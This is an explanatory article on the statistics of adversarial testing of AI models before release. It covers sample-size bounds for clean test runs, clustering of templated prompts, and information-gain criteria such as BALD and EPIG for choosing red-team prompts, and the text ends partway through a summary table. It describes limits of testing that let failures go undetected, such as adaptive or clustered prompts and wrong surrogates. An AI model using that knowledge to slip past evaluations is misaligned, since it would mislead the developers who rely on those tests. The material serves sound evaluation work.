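# Choosing adversarial tests by information gain, and sample-size guarantees when tests are adaptive and deployment differs

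## What a test campaign must show, and how many random tests it takes

Companies that build AI models test them before release, partly with adversarial inputs meant to make the model fail, such as a forbidden request in disguise. Each test requires running the model and having a person or a second model judge the output, so a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that users will later send. Experimental design helps the tester choose among possible tests by ranking them by how much the tester can expect to learn from each one. Sampling theory gives the number of tests needed to state, with a chosen confidence, that the model fails no more often than some limit. The two are hard to combine because the simplest sampling guarantees hold for inputs drawn at random from real use, and a tester who picks the most informative inputs is no longer drawing at random.

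### What the failure rate measures

A failure rate applies to one fixed model. For a deployed language model, more than the trained weights must stay fixed. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, also counts the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the settings for generating text, and the retrieval, filters and routing around the model, since a change in any of these can change how often the service fails. A scoring rule, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human reviewer, labels each output 1 for a failure or 0 for anything else.

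Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an input can pass on one run and fail on the next. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound this probability for a single prompt. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts from the same quantity, and makes the point that a prompt with no failures in its first few runs may still have an f(x) above zero. The failure rate is the average of f(x) over all inputs, with each input counted as often as it occurs:

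failure rate under P = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Here P is the deployment distribution, the distribution of inputs the model receives in use. Reliability engineers call it the operational profile. Q is the test distribution, the distribution the test inputs come from. A model can have very different failure rates under P and Q. An adversarial test input is one the tester selects because it looks likely to cause a failure, however rarely users would send it. A campaign of such inputs has a Q far from P.

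For example, suppose a company runs a support assistant that receives ordinary requests, long conversations, and obfuscated requests, in which users disguise what they are asking for.

| Input group | Share of use | Failure rate within the group | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Long conversations | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Obfuscated requests | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
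| All use | 100% | | 0.28% |

The overall failure rate is 0.28%, or about one request in 357. Obfuscated requests make up 1% of the traffic but cause more than a third of the failures. The tester does not know the values in the last two columns and has to learn about them by testing.

### Finding failures and bounding their frequency

A test campaign can aim to find failures so that developers can fix them, or to bound how often failures will occur in use. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls the first debug testing and the second operational testing. Debug testers look for inputs that make the software fail, while operational testers run it on the mix of inputs it will meet in service and observe any failures that occur.

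With 300 tests of the support assistant, a debug tester who sends only obfuscated requests can expect about 30 failures, which is plenty to work on, while an operational tester who draws requests from P can expect 0.84. But the debug tester's 10% is the failure rate under Q. It does not directly estimate the 0.28% failure rate users will experience, unless the tester corrects for the selection with importance weights, which scale each result by how common its input is in use compared with the tests.

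A model can also have a long list of failures and still be reliable. The classic evidence comes from Edward Adams's study of nine large IBM software products. By Zhao's account, about a third of the faults in it were of a kind that each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, raise the same worry about self-driving cars, whose developers prefer staging dangerous scenarios to slowly accumulating ordinary miles. The staged scenarios might uncover many faults whose removal makes the roads hardly any safer.

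Random testing is not always the better choice. Frankl and colleagues compared it with debug testing by how reliable the software was after repair, and they constructed cases where each approach produced the more reliable software. Debug testing does well when the tester guesses correctly where the faults are and those faults matter in use. Zhao adds that one campaign can both find faults and estimate reliability if the tester designs the sampling carefully and uses an estimator that corrects for the sampling design.

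### Entropy and mutual information

A tester who wants to choose tests by how much information they give needs a measure of uncertainty, and entropy is the standard one. For an unknown whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two possible outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits, because it always lands heads.

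The mutual information between two unknowns is the average fall in the entropy of one when an observer learns the other. Suppose a bag holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone draws one at random. The identity of the coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A toss comes up tails a quarter of the time, in which case the coin must be fair and no uncertainty remains. It comes up heads three quarters of the time, which makes the two-headed coin twice as likely as the fair one and leaves 0.92 bits. On average 0.69 bits remain, so the toss provides 0.31 bits about which coin it is. If the observer already knew the coin was fair, the toss would still have 1 bit of entropy but would provide no information about which coin it is.

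A test's outcome can't provide more information than its entropy, so random tests of a good model provide little. The support assistant will almost surely pass on a request drawn at random from its traffic, so the result has an entropy of only 0.028 bits. For one obfuscated request, the figure is 0.47 bits. These are upper limits, and how much of that information a tester gets depends on what the tester wants to know. Still, a seventeenfold difference in the limit is a good reason to want to choose tests rather than draw them at random.

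### The clean-run bound

Operational testing usually produces a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the tests, the failure rate is at most ε. The tester sets ε, the highest failure rate the company can tolerate, and δ, the risk of passing a model that should fail because the tests drawn happened to be too easy.

The simplest case is a clean run, in which no test fails. Suppose that the true failure rate is above ε. One input drawn from P then passes with probability below 1 − ε, and n independent inputs all pass with probability below (1 − ε)^n. If the tester picks n large enough to make this number no greater than δ, a model that is worse than ε has at most a δ chance of coming through clean. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

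n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

At δ = 0.05 and ε = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 clean tests. At ε = 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. Each further tenfold reduction in ε requires about ten times as many tests, so for the rarest harms a clean run of any practical size is weak evidence.

The 95% describes the test procedure. Among models that fail more than 1% of the time, at most one in twenty would pass 299 random tests without a failure. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) proves the 2,995 figure for false alarms by a detector of AI-written text. It points out that the bound is not a 95% probability that this particular system is good enough. A tester who wants that probability has to supply a prior belief about the failure rate. The bound is also not a prediction that no failures will occur.

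Solving the formula for the failure rate gives an upper bound of 1 − δ^(1/n) after n tests with no failures. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, this is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and gave it as valid for n above 30. The same bound applies to published AI evaluations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, would bound the harm rate at 0.57%. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that a system for turning written requirements into engineering models had no failures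 in 604 cases, which bounds its failure rate at about 0.5%. The paper limits this claim to the mixture of prompts and models in the tests.

### When some tests fail

Even though the support assistant fails less than 1% of the time, 299 random tests have only a 43% chance of producing no failures. The tester therefore needs a bound that allows for a few failures.

Clopper and Pearson published the standard one in 1934. If k of n independent tests fail, the upper bound is the failure rate p at which a result as good as this, k failures or fewer, would have probability exactly δ:

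Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n. With k = 0 the sum shrinks to (1 − p)^n and the clean-run formula comes back. A tester who wants a lower bound as well splits the risk and puts δ/2 on each side, as Nazeri and colleagues do, and this raises the clean-run requirement for 1% from 299 tests to 368.

The number of tests needed rises quickly with the number of failures allowed. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model reads long sequences of events without error, and its 299 tests with no failures certify a success rate of at least 99.003%. One failure would have lowered the certified rate to 98.4%, and certifying 99% with one failure takes 473 tests. For a looser standard, a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026) lists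 45 tests with no failures and 77, 105 and 132 tests with one, two and three failures.

Those extra tests make a model that meets the limit more likely to pass. With a 1% limit, the support assistant has a 43% chance of passing with 299 tests and no failures allowed, 62% with 473 tests and one failure allowed, and 83% with 773 tests and three allowed. The tester has to choose a plan before testing starts. A tester who runs 299 tests, sees one failure and then continues to 473 has given the model two chances to pass, so the risk of passing a model that exceeds the limit is higher than the stated 5%.

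Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound that needs no computer. For n independent results, the true rate exceeds the observed rate by more than a margin t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

The number of tests Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the inverse square of the margin. At 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes 14,979 tests and a margin of a tenth of a point takes about 1.5 million, compared with 299 and 2,995 for a run with no failures at the same values. Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests because it allows for results that vary as much as flips of a fair coin, while the results of a model that rarely fails vary very little. The inequality also covers graded scores between 0 and 1, but a tester has little reason to use it for plain passes and failures. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*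 (Langford, 2005) compares the two methods on 38 errors in 100 tests, where Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 26% to 50% and the exact calculation gives 30% to 47%. The gap widens as the error rate falls. Langford is much more critical of the common habit of taking the observed rate plus or minus two standard deviations, which gives an interval of zero width when no test fails, even though a finite number of tests cannot prove that a model never fails.

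### Why a larger model does not need more tests

These formulas don't depend on the size of the model. PAC bounds in machine learning usually include a complexity term because the learner chooses a hypothesis after seeing the data. Here the model is fixed before the random tests are drawn, so the bounds don't need that term.

Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC framework in 1984 to analyse learning. In this framework, as described in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024), a learner receives labelled examples and picks a rule that fits them from a class H of possible rules. A large class will contain some bad rules that fit the examples by luck, and the learner may well pick one, so a guarantee must hold for every rule in H at once. Dividing the risk δ equally among the rules achieves this and adds ln|H| to the ln(1/δ) in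 the bound. With a million possible rules, the number of examples needed for a 1% error rate rises from about 300 to about 1,700.

A tester is not choosing among hypotheses, so needs no extra tests to account for that choice. The model was finished before the tests existed, so there is only one failure rate to bound, and each test is like a toss of the same coin with an unknown bias. Langford calls the result the test set bound, and stresses that the developer must commit to the model without knowledge of the test examples. More tests are needed if the developer uses them to choose a model. A company that runs the same inputs on 20 candidate versions and ships one that passed every test faces Valiant's problem with |H| = 20, and needs 597 clean tests for a 1% bound instead of 299.

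### What the count takes for granted

The figure of 299 rests on five assumptions: the tests are independent, they come from P, the tester chose them and their number in advance, the scoring is sound, and the model in use is the one tested. Adversarial testing deliberately draws tests from a different distribution, Q, instead of P. The bound then covers the failure rate under Q, and users may encounter failures on inputs that Q almost never produces.

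Adaptive testing, in which the next input depends on earlier results, violates the assumption that inputs are chosen in advance, and usually the assumption of independence too. On Kaur's strict view, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial, and a second trial would need another operator to start afresh. This is the safe way to count under the formulas above, but it discards most of what the expert learned.

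Scoring errors carry over into the bound. If the scoring rule misses half of all failures, 299 tests with no detected failures bound the detected failure rate at 1% but the real failure rate at only 2%. Asking an automated judge the same question again does not help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured how closely ten ratings of one item by the same language model agree on the VerifyBench benchmark, and found that the ten carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. The bound also applies only to the model version tested. Zhao cites work that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

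### Clustered prompts

Independence fails most often because test authors, to save time, write a template and fill it in many ways. A model that mishandles one version will often mishandle the others, so the tester learns less from the twenty-fifth version than from the first.

Survey statisticians have a correction for this, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes over from Leslie Kish's work of 1965. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For clusters of equal size m it is

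DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample is about 0.29n.

So a tester with 12 templates of 25 prompts has 300 prompts and an effective sample of 88. If all 300 pass, putting 88 into the clean-run formula raises the upper bound from 1% to 3.3%. Kaur regards this substitution as a rough guide, because the design effect corrects a variance and the exact formula requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, is sounder. For the same 300 clean prompts and the same ρ, it gives a bound of about 2.0%. The substitution therefore overcorrects here, but ignoring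 clustering gives a bound only half the beta-binomial figure.

Repeated runs of one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but did not report how many were bad. The published numbers give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a bad response, but they are not enough to calculate the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to the rate at which users encounter them.

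Measured values of ρ vary widely. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, ρ was 0.258 with 20 responses per prompt, which reduced 2,400 responses to an effective sample of 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ of around 0.9. Its effective sample is about 130, and its confidence intervals are six times wider than they would be if the questions were independent, too wide to separate three leading models that had seemed to differ. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) groups easy tasks into families of four similar prompts, and failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others. For the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one prompt with a failure, while the other three passed on all six runs.

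So a tester cannot guess ρ from how the prompts look, and cannot estimate it from a run with no failures, because there is no variance to divide between templates. The tester has to take ρ from an earlier campaign on a similar model, or assume a value high enough to be safe.

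## Which information a test should give

The entropy of a test's outcome is only an upper limit on how much a tester can learn from it. Some tests with very unpredictable outcomes provide no information about a model's weaknesses, and some attacks that nearly always work provide almost none. To rank candidate tests, a tester has to specify what they want to learn and calculate how much each test is likely to reduce their uncertainty about it.

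### Expected information gain

The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced this calculation in 1956, for experiments that aim to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Let θ be the unknown, for example whether the model has a certain weakness, and let y be the outcome of test x. The tester starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each value of θ, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of each outcome under each value. Bayes' rule turns these into a posterior, the tester's probabilities for θ after seeing y. The expected information gain is the prior entropy minus the average posterior entropy:

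EIG(x) = H[θ] − Σ_y p(y | x) · H[θ | y, x]

The formula averages over outcomes because the tester has to choose the test before seeing the result. A particular outcome can leave the tester less certain, but the average gain is never negative.

In this form the calculation needs a new posterior for every candidate and every outcome, or 20,000 posteriors for 10,000 pass/fail prompts. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid this by turning the formula round. The gain is the average, over θ and y together, of the logarithm of p(θ | y, x) / p(θ). By Bayes' rule this ratio equals p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x). Putting the new ratio into the average and splitting the logarithm gives

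EIG(x) = H[y | x] − Σ_θ p(θ) · H[y | x, θ]

H[y | x] is the predictive entropy, the tester's present uncertainty about the outcome. The sum is the expected conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the tester knew θ. Both terms use only the tester's current beliefs. For a pass/fail test, let h(p) be the entropy of an event with probability p, and let f_θ(x) be the model's chance of failing under θ. Then

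EIG(x) = h(average of f_θ(x)) − average of h(f_θ(x))

where both averages run over the tester's beliefs about θ. Houlsby and colleagues call this criterion Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because the gain is large when different values of θ lead to confident but conflicting predictions.

### Three tests for one weakness

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a certain weakness, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The tester can choose among three prompts.

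| Prompt | Chance of failure with the weakness | Chance of failure without it | Predictive entropy | Expected conditional entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating prompt | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Reliable attack | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.384 | 0.378 | 0.007 bits |
| Coin-flip prompt | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 bits |

A failure on the discriminating prompt raises the probability of the weakness from 50% to 90%, and a pass lowers it to 10%. The reliable attack makes the model fail 92.5% of the time, so a red team that counts successful attacks would rate it the best of the three. But a failure on it raises the probability of the weakness only to 51%, and the tester would need more than 80 runs of it to learn as much as from one run of the discriminating prompt. The coin-flip prompt's outcome is as hard to predict as the discriminating prompt's,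 but all of that unpredictability comes from the model's random choice of words, so knowing about the weakness would not reduce it.

A tester who picks the prompt with the least predictable outcome therefore can't tell the discriminating prompt from the one whose outcome is a coin flip. This shortcut is safe when the expected conditional entropy is the same for every test. That entropy is zero for every test if θ fully determines the outcome, as it might when the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt and the scoring rule makes no mistakes. Houlsby and colleagues point out that when some outcomes are noisier than others, the shortcut leads to repeated queries in the noisiest regions.

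Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested the shortcut of choosing questions by predictive entropy alone in the game of 20 Questions, where a language model asks yes/no questions to identify a hidden target. One of their examples is the question of whether a hidden celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer has 0.89 bits of entropy, but 0.88 of those would remain even if the questioner knew who the celebrity was. Across six language models and three categories of target, choosing questions by the full information gain had a higher success rate than the shortcut in all 18 combinations, by 5 to 25 percentage points. With GPT-4o, the success rate on celebrities was 86% using information gain and 64% using predictive entropy. Each combination had only 100 targets, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why information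 gain did better in all 18. The shortcut also saves no computation, because both terms of the information gain come from the same predictions.

### Information about the surrogate's parameters

The example had an obvious unknown, but in a full campaign the tester has to choose which unknown to learn about. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, showed that three different choices lead to three different criteria for selecting data.

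One possible unknown is θ, the parameters of a surrogate model, which takes little compute to run and predicts how the tested model will do on inputs not yet tried. The tester ranks candidate tests by an acquisition function, a score computed from the surrogate's predictions. When that score is the information gain about θ, it is BALD in its usual sense. The tester can estimate it from an ensemble of surrogates by treating each member as one possible θ. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) does this with the trees of a random forest. A prompt scores 0.53 bits if half the members give it a 0.9 chance of failure and half give it 0.1, but zero if all of them give it 0.5.

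BALD can choose poor tests when the parameters it gives information about don't matter in use. Its formula does not contain the deployment distribution P, so it does not distinguish tests on common requests from tests on inputs nobody sends. Bickford Smith and colleagues give an example using a surrogate in which nearby points have similar values and distant points are almost unrelated. The goal is to predict the values at inputs between 0 and 1, but the learner takes M measurements at the points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². Each measurement provides about half a bit of new information about the values near it. As M grows, the total information grows without limit, while the information about the interval from 0 to 1 falls to zero because even the nearest measurement gets farther away.

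Large pools of candidates make this worse, because they contain more odd inputs. In an experiment on artificial data, Bickford Smith and colleagues let each method choose 50 inputs from a pool of 100,000 and repeated the run 100 times. BALD produced a much less accurate model than random selection did. Red teams could face the same problem, because a pool of machine-generated attacks is both large and full of strange inputs.

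Houlsby and colleagues give a partial remedy for a tester who knows which parameters matter. The tester divides θ into parameters of interest and nuisance parameters, averages the predictions over the nuisance parameters, and calculates the information gain about the parameters of interest. This is rarely practical when the surrogate is a neural network, because nobody knows which weights affect the predictions that matter.

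### Information about outcomes in use

A tester can avoid the problem by taking the outcomes of deployment inputs as the unknown. Let x* be an input drawn from P, and y* the outcome the model would have on it. The expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, is the mutual information between the two outcomes, averaged over P:

EPIG(x) = Σ_x* P(x*) · I(y ; y* | x, x*)

MacKay proposed nearly the same criterion for a fixed set of target inputs and called it mean marginal information gain. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) revived it for neural networks, and Bickford Smith and colleagues developed it further. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) compares Lindley's measure with its predictive counterpart in general. If the outcomes are independent once θ is known, a test can give information about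 y* only through θ, so EPIG is never larger than BALD.

Suppose the tester suspects two unrelated weaknesses and gives each a probability of one half. One affects requests with a pasted document, which make up 9% of use, and the other affects requests in Morse code, which make up 0.01%. For each weakness, the tester has a prompt that fails with probability 0.9 if the weakness is present and 0.1 if it is absent, so each prompt scores 0.53 bits under BALD. If every affected request has the same chances of failure, one run of the prompt provides 0.32 bits about the outcome of one such request. Averaged over all use, the pasted-document prompt scores 0.029 bits and the Morse prompt 0.00003.

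To calculate EPIG, the tester needs a sample of inputs from P but not their outcomes. A company could therefore use logged requests as targets even if privacy rules stop its reviewers from reading the replies. EPIG takes more computation than BALD, about 100 times as much per candidate with 100 ensemble members and 100 target inputs. The surrogate does not need special training, though. *When, Where, How* (2026) calculates a version of EPIG with a frozen foundation model for tables, which takes the labelled examples as part of its input. In this version, the score for a given target is zero if and only if no possible outcome of the test would change the prediction for that target.

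In the experiments of Bickford Smith and colleagues, EPIG beat or matched BALD on three standard datasets with two kinds of model. Its lead was largest when the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens but the pool contained all ten digits. It kept most of that lead when the target inputs came from the pool instead of the true target distribution. These experiments measured how well a model learned to classify, which is close to a surrogate's task but differs from estimating a failure rate. Kirsch and colleagues describe cases where EPIG should do no better than BALD. If irrelevant inputs teach a model general features that it needs everywhere, such as how to recognise edges in images, then the unusual inputs BALD chooses are still useful.

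### Information about the average failure rate

Choosing tests by EPIG reduces uncertainty about individual requests, but a release decision often depends on the overall failure rate, F = Σ P(x) · f(x). Suppose a tester knows that the model mishandles exactly one of two equally common date formats, but not which. A test that shows which format fails has a high EPIG but provides no information about F, because F is the same in either case.

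If the tester's beliefs about F and the test result are jointly Gaussian, the gain has a simple form. A Gaussian unknown with variance σ² has entropy ½ log₂(2πeσ²), so the information gain about F is

½ log₂(variance of F before the test / variance of F after it)

A test that halves the variance provides half a bit. The gain rises with the logarithm of the factor by which a test shrinks the variance, so the test with the highest gain also leaves the least variance. The tester can calculate the remaining variance before running anything, because under Gaussian beliefs it does not depend on the result. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses the same fact to simplify expected predictive information gain (EPIG).

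The reduction in variance is Cov(F, y)² / Var(y), where the covariance is an average over use:

Cov(F, y) = Σ_x* P(x*) · Cov(f(x*), f(x))

A test therefore scores well if the model's failures on it are correlated with its failures on many common inputs. Choosing points this way to estimate an average is a form of Bayesian quadrature. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, note that it can need far fewer points than random sampling when inputs have only a few dimensions, but scales badly to inputs with many dimensions, such as text. The Gaussian assumption is also a poor fit for rare failures, because a failure rate cannot fall below zero and one unexpected failure changes the tester's beliefs much more than one more pass does. A tester who only needs to decide whether F exceeds a limit ε can treat the answer to that yes/no question as the unknown instead.

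### Disagreement weighted by loss

Failures can also differ in how much harm they do. Kossen and colleagues consider a tester who wants to estimate a classifier's average loss, where the loss measures how bad each error is. They use a surrogate to predict the correct label of every input in the pool, compute each input's expected loss from those predictions, and average the results. BALD would select inputs where the surrogate's parameters are uncertain, even if those inputs add little to the average loss.

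Their criterion, the expected weighted disagreement or XWED, starts from BALD and multiplies the term for each possible label y by the loss L(y) that the classifier would incur if y were correct. Let π(y | x, θ) be the surrogate's probability for label y under parameters θ, and π(y | x) its average over θ. Collecting the terms gives

XWED(x) = Σ_y L(y) · average over θ of π(y | x, θ) · log₂[π(y | x, θ) / π(y | x)]

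If the loss is 1 for every label, this is BALD. For a pass/fail test, the outcome replaces the label, and L is the severity for a failure and zero for a pass. The discriminating prompt scores 0.27 times its severity. If it might leak customer data, with a severity of 10, it scores ten times as high as if it might produce a rude reply, with a severity of 1. The reliable attack scores 0.0005 times its severity. The weighted score is no longer a fall in entropy, so it isn't in bits.

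To compare the criteria, Kossen and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 2,000 images that included no sevens, then estimated its loss on a pool of 60,000 images that did. XWED first selected mostly sevens, where the classifier was sure to do badly, and moved on to other digits once the surrogate had learned the loss on sevens. It gave the most accurate estimates over 100 runs. BALD's error fell much more slowly at first but caught up later. Sampling in proportion to expected loss selected almost only sevens, which worked at first but left the surrogate with too little data on the other digits. All three criteria beat random testing when the surrogate supplied the estimate, but BALD no longer did when the estimator reweighted the selected results instead.

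XWED has a flaw too, because it can favor images whose labels do not help estimate the loss. Suppose the classifier labels an image as an 8 and the surrogate's parameters disagree about whether it is a 3 or a 5. The classifier is wrong either way, so if every error has the same loss, the true label cannot change the estimated loss. XWED still gives the image the full BALD score because it weights disagreement by the size of the loss, not by how much the loss might change.

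### Information about the boundary of the failing region

Developers who want to block or repair the failing inputs need to know where the failures begin. They can fix a threshold τ, such as a 10% chance of failure, and take as the unknown whether f(x*) lies above it:

boundary gain(x) = Σ_x* P(x*) · I(whether f(x*) > τ ; y | x)

Suppose the support assistant follows its rules up to a certain turn in a conversation and always breaks them after that, and the tester considers 1,024 cut-off points equally likely. Each test in the middle of the remaining range rules out half of the remaining points and provides 1 bit of information, so ten tests find the cut-off. If the scoring rule mislabels one result in ten, each test provides at most 0.53 bits and the tester needs at least 19 tests.

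The failure rate depends on both the cut-off and the share of conversations that run past it, which the tester can get from traffic logs without running more tests. Ten tests and a log would then replace thousands of random draws. This works only if there is a single cut-off. If the assistant also breaks its rules in some short conversations, the ten tests are unlikely to reveal it, because the tester stops testing short conversations almost at once.

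### When the surrogate is wrong

MacKay warned that all his criteria assume the true explanation is among the hypotheses under consideration, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches reality. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, explains that the influence of a bad prior fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not fix a misspecified model.

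Selecting the tests adds to the surrogate's error. Suppose a very crude surrogate assigns the same failure rate to every request to the support assistant. If the tester draws requests from P, the fitted rate approaches 0.28%, which is the correct average even though the surrogate is wrong about every group. If the tester divides the tests equally among ordinary requests, long conversations and obfuscated requests, the fitted rate approaches 3.7%, about thirteen times the correct average. Running more tests in these proportions reduces the surrogate's uncertainty without correcting the rate.

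Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse the general case. Let f be the truth, f̄ the surrogate in the chosen class that does best on P, and f̂ the surrogate fitted to the selected tests. The mean squared error over P is

E[(f̄ − f)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 E[(f̄ − f)(f̂ − f̄)]

No amount of testing can remove the squared difference between the best surrogate, f̄, and f. The squared difference between the fitted surrogate, f̂, and f̄ depends on which tests the tester selects. The product term increases the error if f̂ − f̄ and f̄ − f have the same sign, and reduces it if they have opposite signs. In the crude example, the product term is zero and the selection adds (3.7% − 0.28%)² to the error.

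Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on this error for a finite class of surrogates. One term in the bound is the square of the worst misspecification times the largest importance weight, which is the largest ratio of an input's probability in use to its probability among the tests. Ordinary requests make up 90% of use, so their weight is 2.7 when they make up a third of the tests, and it would be 90 if they made up only 1%. Expected information gain includes neither this ratio nor the product. Tang and colleagues add both to form a new criterion, which did better than choosing by informativeness alone in their experiments with misspecified models. A simpler precaution is to draw half of the tests at random from P, which keeps every weight at or below 2.

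A flexible surrogate reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the digit experiment, Kossen and colleagues found that, after one label, the limits of their neural network's form caused only 0.031% of the error in the estimate. Nearly all the rest came from imperfect training. They also found that when the test inputs differed from the training data, a surrogate never retrained on test results did no better than random testing. So for a neural surrogate, having too few results from the relevant inputs may matter more than the choice of model class.

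*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) examines how a wrong likelihood distorts the choice of test. The information gain uses the likelihood both to predict outcomes and to update beliefs, so a test can look very informative under the surrogate but yield little information in reality. The paper's method chooses the test with the best worst-case gain when the surrogate's probabilities can be altered within a set distance. To do this, the tester raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. With α = ½, a failure on the discriminating prompt raises the probability of the weakness to 75% instead of 90%, and the robust gain is 0.32 bits instead of 0.53. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary formula, and as α approaches 0, the robust gain of every test approaches zero. The tester has to fix α in advance by judging how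 wrong the surrogate might be. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) treats choosing the allowed distance as an open problem for methods of this kind.

A surrogate that treats an unreliable judge's labels as exact makes a wrong assumption about noise. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) deals with such assumptions and with outliers. The tester can also use some tests to check the surrogate. For this, *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes expected discriminatory information, a criterion that gives high scores to experiments whose results would separate rival models and so expose a bad one.

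### Choosing one test at a time

All of these criteria score the next test as if it were the last. Planning a whole series of tests is far harder. Houlsby and colleagues describe the general problem as NP-hard, which in practice means no known method solves large cases exactly in reasonable time. Testers therefore choose greedily. They run the test that scores best, update their beliefs and choose again.

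Greedy choice fails when tests are useful only in combination. Suppose a tester has an automated judge but doesn't know whether it writes 1 for a failure or for a pass. Running the discriminating prompt alone then provides no information about the weakness, because the tester can't interpret the result. Showing the judge a known failure alone provides none either. Together the two tests provide 0.53 bits, but a greedy tester gives each a score of zero and may never run them.

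This can't happen if the unknown includes everything the outcomes depend on, in this case both the weakness and the judge's coding. Each further test then adds at most as much information as it would have added earlier, a property called submodularity. Kirsch and colleagues explain that BALD has this property for batches of tests, so a greedily built batch is guaranteed to provide at least 63% of the information in the best batch of the same size. EPIG lacks the property and the guarantee, though they saw no loss from this in their experiments. The 63% guarantee does not cover tests chosen one at a time based on earlier results. Houlsby and colleagues cite work in which greedy choice came close to the best possible in that setting, but Kirsch and colleagues point out that neither BALD nor EPIG meets the condition that the general guarantee for that setting requires.

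If the tester scores all candidates once and takes the top ten, they may be ten versions of the same prompt. One run of the discriminating prompt provides 0.53 bits, two runs provide 0.74, and each further run adds less. The tester should therefore score the batch as a whole, but this means accounting for every possible combination of results. Ten pass/fail tests have 1,024 combinations, and each added test doubles that number.

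Looking more than one question ahead is possible, but it takes extra training. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play 20 Questions with one reward for the information gain of the current question and another for reaching the answer within three questions. The training more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but a 14-billion-parameter model improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

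### Matching the criterion to the aim

| Aim | Criterion | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm or rule out a suspected weakness | Information gain about whether the model has it | The assumed failure chances may be wrong |
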